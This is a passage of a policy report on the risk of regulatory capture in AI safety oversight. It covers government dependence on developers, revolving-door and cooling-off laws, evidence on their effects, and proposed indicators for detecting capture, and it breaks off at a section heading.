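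In this dispute, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its product and the government wanted looser ones, so it wasn't a case of regulatory capture. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't hold "a private veto over lawful operations." That is a reasonable point about who should decide how to fight a war, but the government's methods also gave other developers a reason to avoid criticizing its AI policy. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If developers come to earn more from the Pentagon, they will have more to lose by supporting a safety standard that the administration opposes.

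### Dependence on expertise and access

Even a government that buys little from AI developers needs their knowledge and models. As a customer, the Pentagon can insist on testing a model before using it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude, and that Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. CAISI tests models only by agreement, and it cannot withhold a purchase if a developer refuses.

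The government also depends on developers to explain what new models can do. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. This may have been a public service, because attackers could do great damage with a model that finds software flaws. But it also meant that officials learned about a possible danger from the company that would have to comply with any rule on it. Contract records might not show this relationship, because no payment was involved.

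Outside evaluators also depend on AI developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can carry out long and potentially dangerous tasks on their own, has said that developers don't pay it for evaluations. But it still relies on them for early access to models and for information about how they were trained. Refusing payment removes the pressure that credit rating agencies face from the issuers who pay them, but a developer can still stop cooperating.

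Events at OpenAI in October 2026 show how fragile these arrangements can be. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust," according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

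The public record doesn't show what the researchers told METR or whether OpenAI's rules allowed it. A company has legitimate reasons to protect secrets, such as how it guards a model against theft. Whoever is right, employees at any developer may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. An evaluator that receives only what the company has approved could test honestly and still miss a problem that the company's staff know about.

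### Arguments from national competition

AI developers and defense contractors both appeal to national security, but contractors usually cite foreign threats to argue for more spending, while developers often cite competition with China to argue for fewer rules. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin that leading AI companies are "framing too much regulation as a national security liability."

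The argument that a safety rule would weaken national security is sometimes correct, since a rule that delayed a useful defensive system by a year could leave the country more exposed. But it is hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast American AI would have advanced without a particular safety test, whereas an auditor can compare the price of a missile with an earlier estimate. A developer should at least be able to say how long the test would take, what it would cost and which capability it would delay. Officials could then compare the test's length with the time developers already spend on their own testing.

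Courts and officials may also be reluctant to question claims about national security. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict. That deference helped the government against a developer, but it could help developers if officials decide that a safety standard would weaken the country.

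The White House has been willing to require little of AI developers in testing new models. Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new models before release. The Bulletin reports that the order was a softer version of an earlier proposal, and that Trump signed it after the former White House adviser David Sacks had adjusted and approved it. That sequence is consistent with industry influence, but also with an administration that already preferred voluntary measures, and the published account doesn't give the reasons for the edits.

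### Whether capture is easier without procurement

Capture is arguably easier in AI than in defense. Auditors can examine the price and product in a weapons contract, but there may be no public record when an AI developer provides free access, a private briefing or an early warning. Defense contractors, like AI developers, know more about their products than officials do, but the Pentagon employs thousands of people to test weapons and can usually refuse to pay for one that doesn't work.

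Growing military use could make safety rules for AI harder to enforce. If commanders rely on a model, a regulator who wants to withdraw it for safety reasons may face opposition from the Pentagon as well as the developer. The Pentagon would be protecting a product it uses, much as members of Congress protect weapons plants in their districts.

There are also two good reasons to expect capture to be harder with AI developers. First, frontier developers compete intensely and often disagree in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over the Illinois bills. In an internal memo that became public during the Pentagon dispute, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater." Officials can ask one developer to criticize another's claims, which is harder when only one company makes a particular submarine. Second, developers with large private revenues don't need official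 favors to survive, so they can oppose the government openly, as Anthropic did. Officials also have fewer contracts to trade for future jobs.

But private revenue also reduces the government's leverage. A company that earns 1 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon would lose little if it refused a safety test and the Pentagon canceled a contract, and it has plenty of money for lobbying and elections. Threats against the company's other customers would hurt it more, as Anthropic found, but the California court ruled that the government had used them unlawfully.

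Rivalry protects the public mainly when developers want different things. If OpenAI persuaded CAISI to overlook a flaw in its model, Anthropic would have reason to complain. But if every developer wanted to drop the same expensive test, none would have reason to object, and the government might have no other source of information with comparable access to the models. Compared with defense, AI therefore probably carries less risk of favoritism toward one company but more risk of leniency toward the whole industry.

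That second risk depends partly on law, because a government can require access to models rather than rely on developers' permission. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A developer that objects can challenge the demand in court or keep the model off the European market, but it can't lawfully sell the model there while refusing access.

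## Whether cooling-off periods and disclosure rules work, and whom they would reach in AI

Even where the law gives a regulator access to a model, the people who test it may hope to work for the company that built it. No general American law stops them from taking a job there. Existing rules mostly limit what former officials may do for a new employer, and many apply only to people who worked on a government contract or on a case involving a named company.

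### What the US rules restrict

The main law is section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute. It restricts representation, which means contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence an official decision. As GAO explains, it has three main parts:

- Former officials may never represent an employer on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial personal part.
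- For two years, they may not represent an employer on a specific matter that fell under their responsibility in their last year in office, even if they did no work on it.
- For one year, former senior officials may not represent an employer before their old agency on any matter at all.

The one-year ban covers broad policy as well as individual cases (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023, *Closing the Revolving Door*), but it applies only to contact with the former agency. A senior lawyer who leaves the SEC can't write to the SEC about a proposed rule, but can discuss the same rule with members of Congress. Whether an official counts as "senior" depends mainly on base salary. The cutoff, which changes every year, was $172,400 in 2021.

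A separate law bars officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a year if they held certain purchasing roles on one of its contracts worth more than $10 million, or made certain decisions worth that much to it. They may still work for a division or affiliate that makes something different.

Two more rules apply only to the Pentagon. Under section 847 of the 2008 defense authorization act, some senior and purchasing officials need a written ethics opinion before they accept pay from a contractor in their first two years out of office. The opinion explains which restrictions apply but doesn't add any. Section 1045 of the 2018 act bars former generals, admirals and their civilian equivalents from lobbying on Pentagon matters for one or two years, depending on rank.

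Section 207 doesn't ban behind-the-scenes help, so a former official who ran a contract may advise the contractor about that contract, as long as the official doesn't contact the agency or share nonpublic information from the old job. Section 1045 is stricter because it also bans behind-the-scenes work that supports lobbying.

Presidents have added limits through ethics pledges that political appointees must sign. President Obama's and President Biden's pledges extended the one-year ban to two years, and President Trump's 2017 pledge barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes the Trump pledge as having broader post-employment bans but weaker internal oversight. Trump revoked his own pledge as he left office in January 2021 and Biden's when he returned in January 2025. No replacement appears to be in force.

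### Three officials who join a developer

Suppose three people leave the government on the same day to join the same AI developer. One managed the Pentagon's $200 million contract with that developer. Another tested one of its models at CAISI. The third drafted general AI policy as a White House adviser.

| Rule | Contract manager | CAISI evaluator | Policy adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime ban on representing the developer on a specific matter | Yes, on the contract | Probably, on that test | No |
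| One-year ban on accepting the developer's pay | Yes | No | No |
| Ethics letter before accepting pay | Yes | No | No |
| One-year ban on contacting the old agency | Only if salary is above the cutoff | Only if salary is above the cutoff | Only if salary is above the cutoff |
| Section 1045 lobbying limits | Only if a general, admiral or civilian equivalent | No | No |

The contract manager faces the most restrictions. The developer can't pay this person for a year, except through a division with different products. Even "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon uses for many of its AI deals, fall under the procurement ethics law when they are for prototypes.

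The evaluator can start the new job the next day. A test that CAISI carried out by agreement with a named company probably counts as a specific matter, which would permanently bar the evaluator from contacting the government about that test on the developer's behalf. But the developer's next model may well count as a new matter. The evaluator can also help the developer prepare for CAISI's future tests without revealing anything confidential.

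The senior-official ban probably wouldn't apply to the evaluator either. In the data Kalmenovitz and colleagues used, the highest base salary on the General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale, was $23,000 to $29,000 below the ban's cutoff. A technical expert on that scale or a similar one would therefore be free to contact CAISI about anything except the old test.

The adviser may have affected the developer's business more than the other two, but faces the fewest limits. The lifetime and two-year bans cover only matters with named parties, and the regulations under section 207 exclude general policies, rules and standards from them. If the adviser's salary was above the cutoff, the one-year ban still applies, but the adviser could tell colleagues at the developer whom to call and what to say. If the salary was below it, only the duty to protect confidential information remains.

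The lifetime and two-year bans probably wouldn't cover a safety standard for five frontier developers. Such a standard might count as a "particular matter", since Pentagon ethics officials told GAO that the term can include policy aimed at a small, identifiable group, such as makers of military aircraft. But the bans also require the matter to involve specific parties. So a CAISI employee paid below the cutoff could write a guideline for all frontier developers, leave, and immediately lobby CAISI to change it.

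### Rules for state and EU officials

Some state laws cover more of this activity than federal law does. For two years, New York's Public Officers Law bars former employees from appearing before their old agency or accepting pay for work on matters before it. The pay ban would cover much of the behind-the-scenes help that federal law allows, and the law would apply to people who leave the office that the RAISE Act created. California bars many former officials from lobbying their old agency for pay for one year.

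Illinois bars state employees from taking any job with a company for a year after they leave government if they took a substantial part in a regulatory or licensing decision that directly applied to it. The rule applies even if the company had no government contract. A decision about one developer's audit might qualify, but a standard for the whole industry probably wouldn't.

The EU's Staff Regulations are more flexible. Former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. In principle, the institution also bars senior officials for one year from lobbying their former colleagues about matters they handled.

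An official who worked on general guidance at the European Commission's AI Office could face restrictions on later jobs even if the guidance named no company. Those restrictions depend on the Commission's willingness to impose them. They don't cover the independent experts who drafted the EU code of practice, because those experts weren't EU staff.

### Staying below the salary cutoff

A salary cutoff is easy to administer, but officials can often avoid crossing it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined about 22 million annual pay records of federal civilian employees from 2004 to 2021. At 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, they found unusually many employees earning just below the cutoff and unusually few just above it.

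They estimate that 49 percent of staff at these agencies respond to the prospect of an industry job, giving up about $6,400 a year to avoid the ban. They put this at 7.4 percent of the average salary, but it is about 3.5 percent of a salary near the cutoff. Staff received fewer promotions and smaller raises as their salaries approached the cutoff. Those who stayed just below it had generally been strong performers, and when they left, they were about twice as likely as other departing staff to become lobbyists.

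The SEC is a useful check because its staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014, and the cluster below the cutoff appeared only after the exemption ended. Enforcement lawyers just above the cutoff also began to bring more cases than those just below it, which suggests that making industry jobs less attractive led them to work harder for the agency.

But lawyers could choose which side of the cutoff to be on. Among lawyers near the cutoff, the share below it rose from 64 percent before the change to 94 percent afterward. The few who stayed above it may already have cared less about industry jobs or more about enforcement. The evidence that the ban changed salaries is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed enforcement.

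Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a model to predict the effects of other policies.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in labor supply to government |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Closer monitoring that doubles the cost of being lenient | −50.2% | −4.1% |

A longer ban does little in this model because officials can avoid it the same way they avoid the shorter one, and they will give up about twice as much pay to do so. Monitoring has a much larger effect, but this follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. If *l* is the amount of leniency, an official's expected loss is ½γ*l*²*z*, where γ reflects the chance and consequences of getting caught and *z* is earning potential. If the reward from industry is roughly *B* × *l*, the official's best choice is *l* = *B*/(γ*z*), so doubling γ halves leniency.

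That makes a reasonable case for investing in monitoring, but it doesn't show how many inspectors it would take to double γ. The estimates also changed a lot between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of the April draft, reports that doubling the restrictions would cut leniency by 2 percent, four times the October figure. The estimated pay sacrifice was $4,000 in April, $11,000 in July and $6,400 in October.

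Congressional staff behave similarly. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* examines a one-year ban on contacting former colleagues that covers staff who earn at least 75 percent of a member's salary, or $130,500 since 2009. From 2008 to 2016, 8,294 yearly salaries fell in the band just below the cutoff and 6,515 in the band just above it. One staff member recalled a colleague turning down a raise to avoid the lobbying ban.

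The cutoff had existed since 1989, but Wirsching found no such pattern before a 2007 law strengthened enforcement and required Congress to publish notices of who was under restriction. This suggests that staff began to avoid the ban once they expected it to matter. Staff were about two percentage points more likely to leave for lobbying in a year when their pay fell below the cutoff, compared with an average rate of 1.5 percent. Some had probably decided to become lobbyists first and then kept their pay below the cutoff, so the lower pay may not have caused the move.

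A rule for AI safety offices should depend on the work officials did, such as testing models or writing standards, rather than on their pay. An evaluator could avoid a pay-based rule by turning down a raise, but would find it much harder to hide having led a test.

### Effects on decisions and on who serves

State revolving-door laws offer some evidence on whether restrictions improve regulators' decisions. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared electricity prices in states that adopted such laws at different times between 1960 and 1996. If the laws made utility commissioners less friendly to power companies, prices should have fallen.

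Industrial prices were about 5 to 9 percent lower in the first four years after a law passed, but the effect then disappeared. Household and commercial prices didn't change significantly. Even the temporary fall may be overstated, because estimated prices were already about 3 to 4 percent below the baseline just before adoption, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that commissioners eventually had to let utilities pass on rising costs, or that utilities found other ways to influence commissioners. Prices are also an ambiguous measure, since a price can be too low to pay for reliable service.

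Studies of more specific decisions are more encouraging. Insurance commissioners who later joined the industry examined insurers more often after states tightened their revolving-door laws. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Brancaccio and Kang showing that municipal bonds became less complex after states limited the later employment of officials who help issue them. This is consistent with less influence by the banks that underwrite the bonds. Complicated AI safety rules could also benefit the companies and consultants who understand them best.

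Fisman and colleagues studied state legislators from 1968 to 2022 and found that cooling-off laws slowed the revolving door. The share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 percent, and the share who did so within two years fell by 5.4 points, from 9.4 percent.

But fewer people ran for office. The laws reduced the number of new candidates per race by 0.14, or about 15 percent of the earlier average of 0.92. Sitting legislators became more likely to seek reelection, and candidates more often ran unopposed. Independents and moderates were especially likely to stay out, perhaps because people with strong ideological motives cared less about later earnings. The results on candidates' education were mixed.

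Utility commissioners reacted differently from legislators. Law and Long found that commissioners whom the law barred from working on their old cases served about three years less than others and were less likely to take private jobs afterward. The sample was only 97 people, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The difference from legislators is still plausible, because a legislator can delay a lobbying ban by staying in office, while a commissioner who stays longer handles more cases and so becomes ineligible for more work.

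A CAISI evaluator is more like a commissioner in this respect. A ban could rule out another possible employer each time the evaluator tests a new developer's model. If badly designed, it might encourage evaluators to leave early or avoid testing the most important models.

### The reporting duty that Congress repealed

Congress also tried disclosure. From 1969, a law required many former Pentagon officers and officials to report jobs with large defense contractors. GAO (1986) checked compliance by comparing lists of people who had left the Pentagon with lists of contractor employees who held security clearances. About 70 percent of those who probably should have reported a job for fiscal 1983 had not.

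In 1985 Congress told the Pentagon to review the reports and enforce the duty. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found that about 4,900 people probably should have reported jobs in fiscal 1986 and 1987, but only 1,450 (about 30 percent) did. The Pentagon had imposed no penalties. It did not write to people who might have missed the requirement until March 1989, when it sent 3,500 letters.

Contractors had to file reports too. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1990) found that a sample of companies had reported about 60 percent of the former officials on the clearance lists. Some omissions came from confusion. Of 16 contractors interviewed, five thought they had to report people who worked for them through consulting firms, five thought they didn't, five weren't sure, and one didn't know that the rules covered consultants.

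Most of the contractors considered the reports a minor task, although about half found repeated filings burdensome. The Pentagon said smaller companies had more trouble. The reporting requirement therefore seems to have failed mainly because the instructions were unclear and nobody punished people for ignoring it.

Congress had paired disclosure with a two-year ban on accepting pay from certain contractors, but the ban covered very few people. GAO counted more than 2,100 ethics opinions, and only about 100 of them barred the person from working for a contractor. The ban covered mid-level officials only if they had spent most of their working days on one major weapons system or at one contractor's site. A general who had commanded a major purchasing organization was allowed to work for any contractor, because subordinates had negotiated the contracts and the general had divided time among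 many programs.

A similarly narrow rule might not cover the head of an AI safety office. If a ban applied only to staff who ran tests, it would exclude a director who set priorities for every test but ran none, even though the director had the most influence.

Congress repealed the reporting duties on February 10, 1996, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), and replaced the old pay ban with the current one-year ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee later proposed restoring annual reports from contractors, but Wifcon shows that the committee's version exempted contracts for commercial products. That exemption could have left out an AI developer that sold the Pentagon the same model it sold everyone else. Senator John McCain also proposed disclosure rules, but the House removed them, according to POGO's *Revolving Door Needs Repair*.

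The Pentagon still keeps the ethics letters that section 847 requires in a database. Its inspector general said in 2014 that the database was of marginal value, but by 2019 found that ethics staff were answering 97 percent of sampled requests within 30 days. The database is of little use to the public if people outside the Pentagon can't see it, and POGO complains in *DoD Revolving Door Database Needs to Get into GEAR* that some requests for the database's records were still open after nearly four years. The letters also cover jobs people were considering, so they aren't a complete list of the jobs they took.

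It is hard to know how often people break the rules. GAO found only a handful of reported Pentagon violations over a decade, but the inspector general doesn't count allegations or investigate all of them. In one case, the inspector general found that a product manager working on a large cloud computing contract had failed to disclose job talks with Amazon and had made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

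### Which reforms the evidence favors

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed much tougher rules for defense. As introduced in 2019, her Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-Corruption Act would have barred large contractors for four years from hiring senior Pentagon officials, or officials who had managed their contracts. It would also have required contractors to report each year on the former senior officials they employed. The bill did not become law.

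A hiring ban improves on section 207 by stopping behind-the-scenes help as well as direct contact. But the Warren bill's four-year ban is longer than the evidence supports, since Emery and Faccio found no gain from hiring officials who had been out of an agency for more than two years. The bill also would not cover the CAISI evaluator or the policy adviser, since neither worked at the Pentagon.

AI proposals have been less specific. A 2023 framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would have created a licensing body for advanced AI, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, but it didn't set out a cooling-off period. It appears that no federal law specifically covers staff who move from AI safety offices to developers.

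Covering more people and activities would probably do more good than lengthening the bans. For example, anyone who tested models or wrote standards at a safety office could face a one-year ban on representing a developer before that office, including on general standards. The ban could also cover behind-the-scenes help with matters before the office, as New York's law does. The former official could still do technical research for the developer.

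*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) supports this kind of tailoring, arguing that restrictions should depend on the agency people leave and the role they take in industry. A former tester may benefit the public by looking for flaws in a developer's next model, but probably not by calling old colleagues to get a test dropped.

Public registers of departing staff would be easier to run for AI than for defense, because an AI safety office has few enough staff to ask each of them about their new job. The office could publish each person's former duties, new employer and any restrictions for two years after departure. The defense record suggests that it would also need to check the answers and fine people who didn't respond. A register would let outsiders review the tests that a departing official had worked on, though it couldn't stop a conflict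 of interest.

Employer certification looks weaker. Since 2011, companies bidding for Pentagon contracts have had to state that former officials working on the contract comply with several post-employment laws. They state this only to the best of their "knowledge and belief," and contractors often don't know which former officials they employ. GAO also found that the statement left out section 1045. An AI developer that volunteers a model for testing doesn't submit a bid, so the government would have to put the certification in the testing agreement or in a filing that state law already requires.

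Limits on people arriving from industry need more care. Federal ethics rules already generally bar new officials for a year from matters involving a former employer. A criminal law also bars officials from work that would affect their own investments, unless they sell the investments or receive a waiver, as David Sacks did. The investment rule matters more for general standards, because a standard may change the value of an official's shares without naming any parties.

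A small office can run short of evaluators if too many have to recuse themselves. If three of its four evaluators came from OpenAI, only the fourth could test OpenAI's next model during the others' first year. Requiring new staff to sell their shares in developers would remove a strong financial conflict and still let the office use their expertise, though they might keep some loyalty to former colleagues.

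Higher pay could help an office keep its experts, but it could also push them over the salary cutoff for the one-year ban. The SEC's large raises in 2003 would have done this to many of its staff, so the government exempted them for more than ten years. If Congress raised AI testers' pay, it should also decide whether the ban should apply to them, instead of leaving that to the salary scale. Higher pay might not make testers stricter, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

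### Whether bans would drive experts away

The most serious objection to new restrictions is that they could make hiring harder for AI safety offices, which already struggle to compete with developers for staff. Many experts may never join if a year in government keeps them from working in the field for another year. The offices would then have fewer conflicts of interest but would also be less able to find problems.

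The evidence on whether cooling-off periods hurt recruitment is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues predict that a two-year ban would reduce the supply of federal workers by only 0.13 percent. But they assumed, rather than measured, how strongly people respond to lifetime pay, and their model doesn't cover the quality of recruits. Their data also come from ordinary federal agencies, where many employees never consider an industry job, while most people qualified to test frontier models probably do.

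The fall of about 15 percent in new legislative candidates is more worrying, although running for office is very different from taking a technical job. Law and Long also cite a report that several lawyers left New York's government after the state restricted post-government employment in 1987. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that current staff may leave before a new rule takes effect.

The cost of a ban to an evaluator depends heavily on which employers it covers. Suppose an evaluator earns $170,000 and could earn $600,000 at a developer. A one-year ban on working anywhere in the industry would cost the evaluator up to $600,000 in lost pay. A ban covering only the developer whose model the evaluator tested might cost nothing if a competitor offered the same salary. But if the evaluator had tested every major developer's models, the narrower ban would cost as much as the industry-wide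 one.

An office could reduce that problem by assigning each evaluator to one or two developers, though its staff would then have less experience comparing models. It could also pay former staff during a cooling-off period. At the salaries in this example, a year's government pay would still leave the evaluator $430,000 short, so paying them would help mainly with shorter bans.

A limit on contacting the office would restrict technical experts much less than a ban on taking the job. A developer could still hire a former evaluator to find flaws in its models, but one that mainly wanted the evaluator's contacts would lose most of what it was paying for if that person couldn't call CAISI for a year. Some talented people would still stay away, since the federal employees who kept their pay below the cutoff tended to be strong performers. An office could start with a one-year contact limit and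 a public register, then see whether applications or staff retention fell before it banned any jobs.

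## Which measurements could reveal capture of AI safety standards

A public register would show where departing AI safety officials went, but not whether they had favored their new employers. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure that. The law professor Cary Coglianese notes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that no index rates American agencies by how captured they are. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that there are no agreed warning signs of capture either.

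### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for any claim of capture, and they are hard to meet in practice. Suppose a draft guideline recommends that developers test whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and the final version omits the test. An investigator would have to show that the test's benefits outweighed its burdens, that removing it helped developers and harmed the public, and that developers pushed for its removal and probably caused it.

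A motive isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing bitterly with his son a few days earlier, which gives the police a suspect but no grounds for a conviction.

A written plan to influence a regulator may be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, shows only what one interested observer expected. A leaked email in which an AI company's policy chief predicts a friendly testing office would be weak evidence for the same reason.

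Carpenter and Moss think the now-defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business, comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of intent and effect elusive. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book, objects that perhaps no case could meet so demanding a standard without controversy. The revolving door makes capture even harder to prove. Bribery requires an explicit agreement, but De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that the revolving door can work without one, so there may be no incriminating document to find.

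For AI safety standards, it therefore makes sense to use measurements to decide what to investigate, and to conclude that capture occurred only when the evidence meets the full standard of proof. An inspector general can use a suspicious number to choose which files to open, even if the number alone proves nothing.

### Why correlation is weak evidence

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed the theory and data on capture. Moss and Carpenter quote its conclusion that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was "scarce," which they thought was still broadly true in 2014. They also say that simple correlations between an interest group's strength and a regulator's decisions are no longer enough. Dal Bó's review covers models of revolving doors, lobbying through information, coercive pressure and influence over committees. A correlation between hiring and lenient rules could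 fit several of these models, and it could also arise without capture.

Identifying who benefits from a regulation isn't enough to establish capture. The economist Roger Noll, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed." Participants' claims of capture are also insufficient evidence. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups that lose a regulatory fight apply the label "capture" differently from groups that win.

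Leniency can also come from politicians. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of mine safety enforcement in which political appointees made a measurable difference beyond the industry's influence. This matters for CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the center's tests became easier to pass, the cause might be the White House's preferences, so an investigator would need evidence that developers were behind the change.

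### The candidate indicators

An indicator is useful only if we should expect its value to differ with and without capture. The table lists seven candidates, each with a comparison that would make it meaningful.

| Indicator | Data source | Baseline | Innocent explanation | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of leavers who join developers, by office | Staff register, checked against tax or payroll records | Leavers from technical offices with no power over developers | Few other employers need these skills | Hire through a law firm, contractor or investor |
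| Time between leaving and joining | Dates of job talks, departure and first pay | Leavers who join universities or unrelated companies | Most people can't afford months without pay | Agree on the job early and delay the start |
| Lobbying spending, sorted by position | Federal and state filings, plus letters on bills | The same company's lobbying on other subjects | A dispute over exports or contracts | Support a rule publicly while a trade group opposes it |
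| Overlap between submissions and final text | All drafts, comments and meeting notes | Success rate of equally sound requests from others | The company was right | Make requests in person, or ask for changes already planned |
| Developers' share of committee seats | Member lists with employers and funders | Committees in other technical industries | Developers have the expertise | Fund academics who hold "independent" seats |
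| Developers' share of evaluators' income | Audited accounts, by client | Auditors in other industries | A new market has few customers | Pay in computing credits or early access |
| Strictness of officials who later join developers | Test records with evaluators' names, plus later careers | Colleagues' findings on the same developers | The developer's models are safer | Hire some strict evaluators to blur the average |

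### Counting leavers in a small office

The share of leavers looks like the simplest of these, but AI safety offices are too small for it to work well as a yearly statistic. Suppose an office has 40 staff, ten leave in a year, and four of the ten join developers. The observed share is 40 percent. A standard formula for small samples, Wilson's, gives a range of plausible values for the underlying share:

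range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.4), n is the number of leavers (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval shows that the long-run share of the office's leavers who go to developers might be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

If seven of the next ten people to leave join developers, a newspaper could report that the share had jumped from 40 to 70 percent. But even if the underlying share were 55 percent in both years, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three people about a quarter of the time.

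Pooling several years of data narrows the range only slowly. A count of 20 out of 50 leavers over five years still leaves a range of 28 to 54 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent, a researcher would need about 97 leavers before the change and 97 after it. At ten leavers a year, that would take almost two decades, and by then the office, its powers and the job market would all be different.

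The interval matters only for judging a tendency. If the question is what happened this year, four out of ten is a complete answer, and an investigator can learn more by finding out which models the four people tested and when they started talking to their new employers. GAO would have needed a sample to investigate this for 1,718 officials, but a small office can do it for everyone.

The register would also need to cover departures unrelated to industry, because leaving out people who retired, moved to a university or simply quit would make the share who joined developers look too high. For example, the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

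### What the gap between jobs leaves out

A short gap between jobs suggests that an official was looking for work while still in office, but the dates of departure and arrival don't show when the conflict of interest began. For example, an evaluator might finish testing a developer's model on March 1, leave the government on June 1, and join the developer two weeks later. The gap would be the same whether job talks began on March 10, after the test, or on February 20, which would mean the evaluator was judging a prospective employer.

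The office should record when an official first discussed a job with a company and compare that date with the date of the official's last decision about the company. This would have revealed the conflict of interest of Darleen Druyun, who negotiated a job with Boeing while still buying its planes. The comparison wouldn't catch an evaluator who hoped for a job but hadn't yet discussed one.

Cooling-off periods also distort the gap. Under a one-year ban, many hires may come in the thirteenth month, which would show that people obeyed the law but not whether they had been strict in office.

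### Sorting lobbying and submissions by what companies wanted

Total lobbying on AI has grown so fast that growth alone is weak evidence of capture. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, with industry organizations hiring 85 percent of them. Sorting lobbying spending by the position each company took would be more useful. A researcher could read each company's letters and testimony on a bill and record whether the company wanted it stricter, looser, or replaced by a different rule. Two people should do this separately, since even trained researchers often disagree about such labels.

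Estimates of lobbying spending on AI safety standards would still be rough, because filings don't divide spending by subject. Better filings would fix that but would still measure effort rather than influence. Coglianese argues that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be observed, because finding it means estimating what regulators would have done without the lobbying.

Comparing submissions with the final text comes closer to measuring influence, provided the researcher looks at what changed between drafts. Counting each group's share of the changes can give the opposite impression from counting how many of its requests succeeded. Suppose officials make ten changes to a draft. Developers had requested 20 changes and got six, while universities had requested four and got three. Developers had requested more of the changes that were made (60% against 30%), but universities had a higher success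 rate (75% against 30%).

- Developers' requests match 60 percent of the changes, and universities' match 30 percent.
- Officials accepted 30 percent of developers' requests and 75 percent of universities' requests.

Developers look dominant in the first calculation mainly because they made more requests. They look weak in the second, but it doesn't account for importance, and their six successful requests could have removed the most important safeguards. A blind rating of the requests by outside experts, covering importance as well as technical quality, would allow a fairer comparison.

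Tran and colleagues report that large computational studies find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain, but they also cite work finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. This disagreement is a reason to check the method on ordinary regulations, where there are far more examples, before relying on it for AI. The method would also miss requests made in unrecorded meetings.

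### Seats, fees and access

The people who write technical standards and the firms that audit developers may have more influence over safety than any official. Wei and colleagues suggest funding both independently of industry. A developer's share of the seats on a standards committee may be a poor measure of its power. Wei and colleagues describe the tactic of joining a committee and repeatedly stalling the discussion, which one member may be able to do if the committee works by consensus. Records of who drafted each clause, and who held it up, would be more informative.

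An evaluator should report the share of its income that comes from its largest developer client, as well as the share from all AI developers. Imagine two audit firms that each earn $10 million a year, 60 percent of it from developers. The first has one developer as a client, and the second has six that pay $1 million each. A developer that left over an unfavorable audit would take 60 percent of the first firm's income but only 10 percent of the second's.

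Neither figure would measure how much an evaluator depends on developers for access to their models. METR would score zero because developers don't pay it for evaluations, even though it relies on them for early access. A fuller record would include free computing, early access, and any occasion when a developer shortened or withdrew that access after a critical report.

### Comparing officials' strictness

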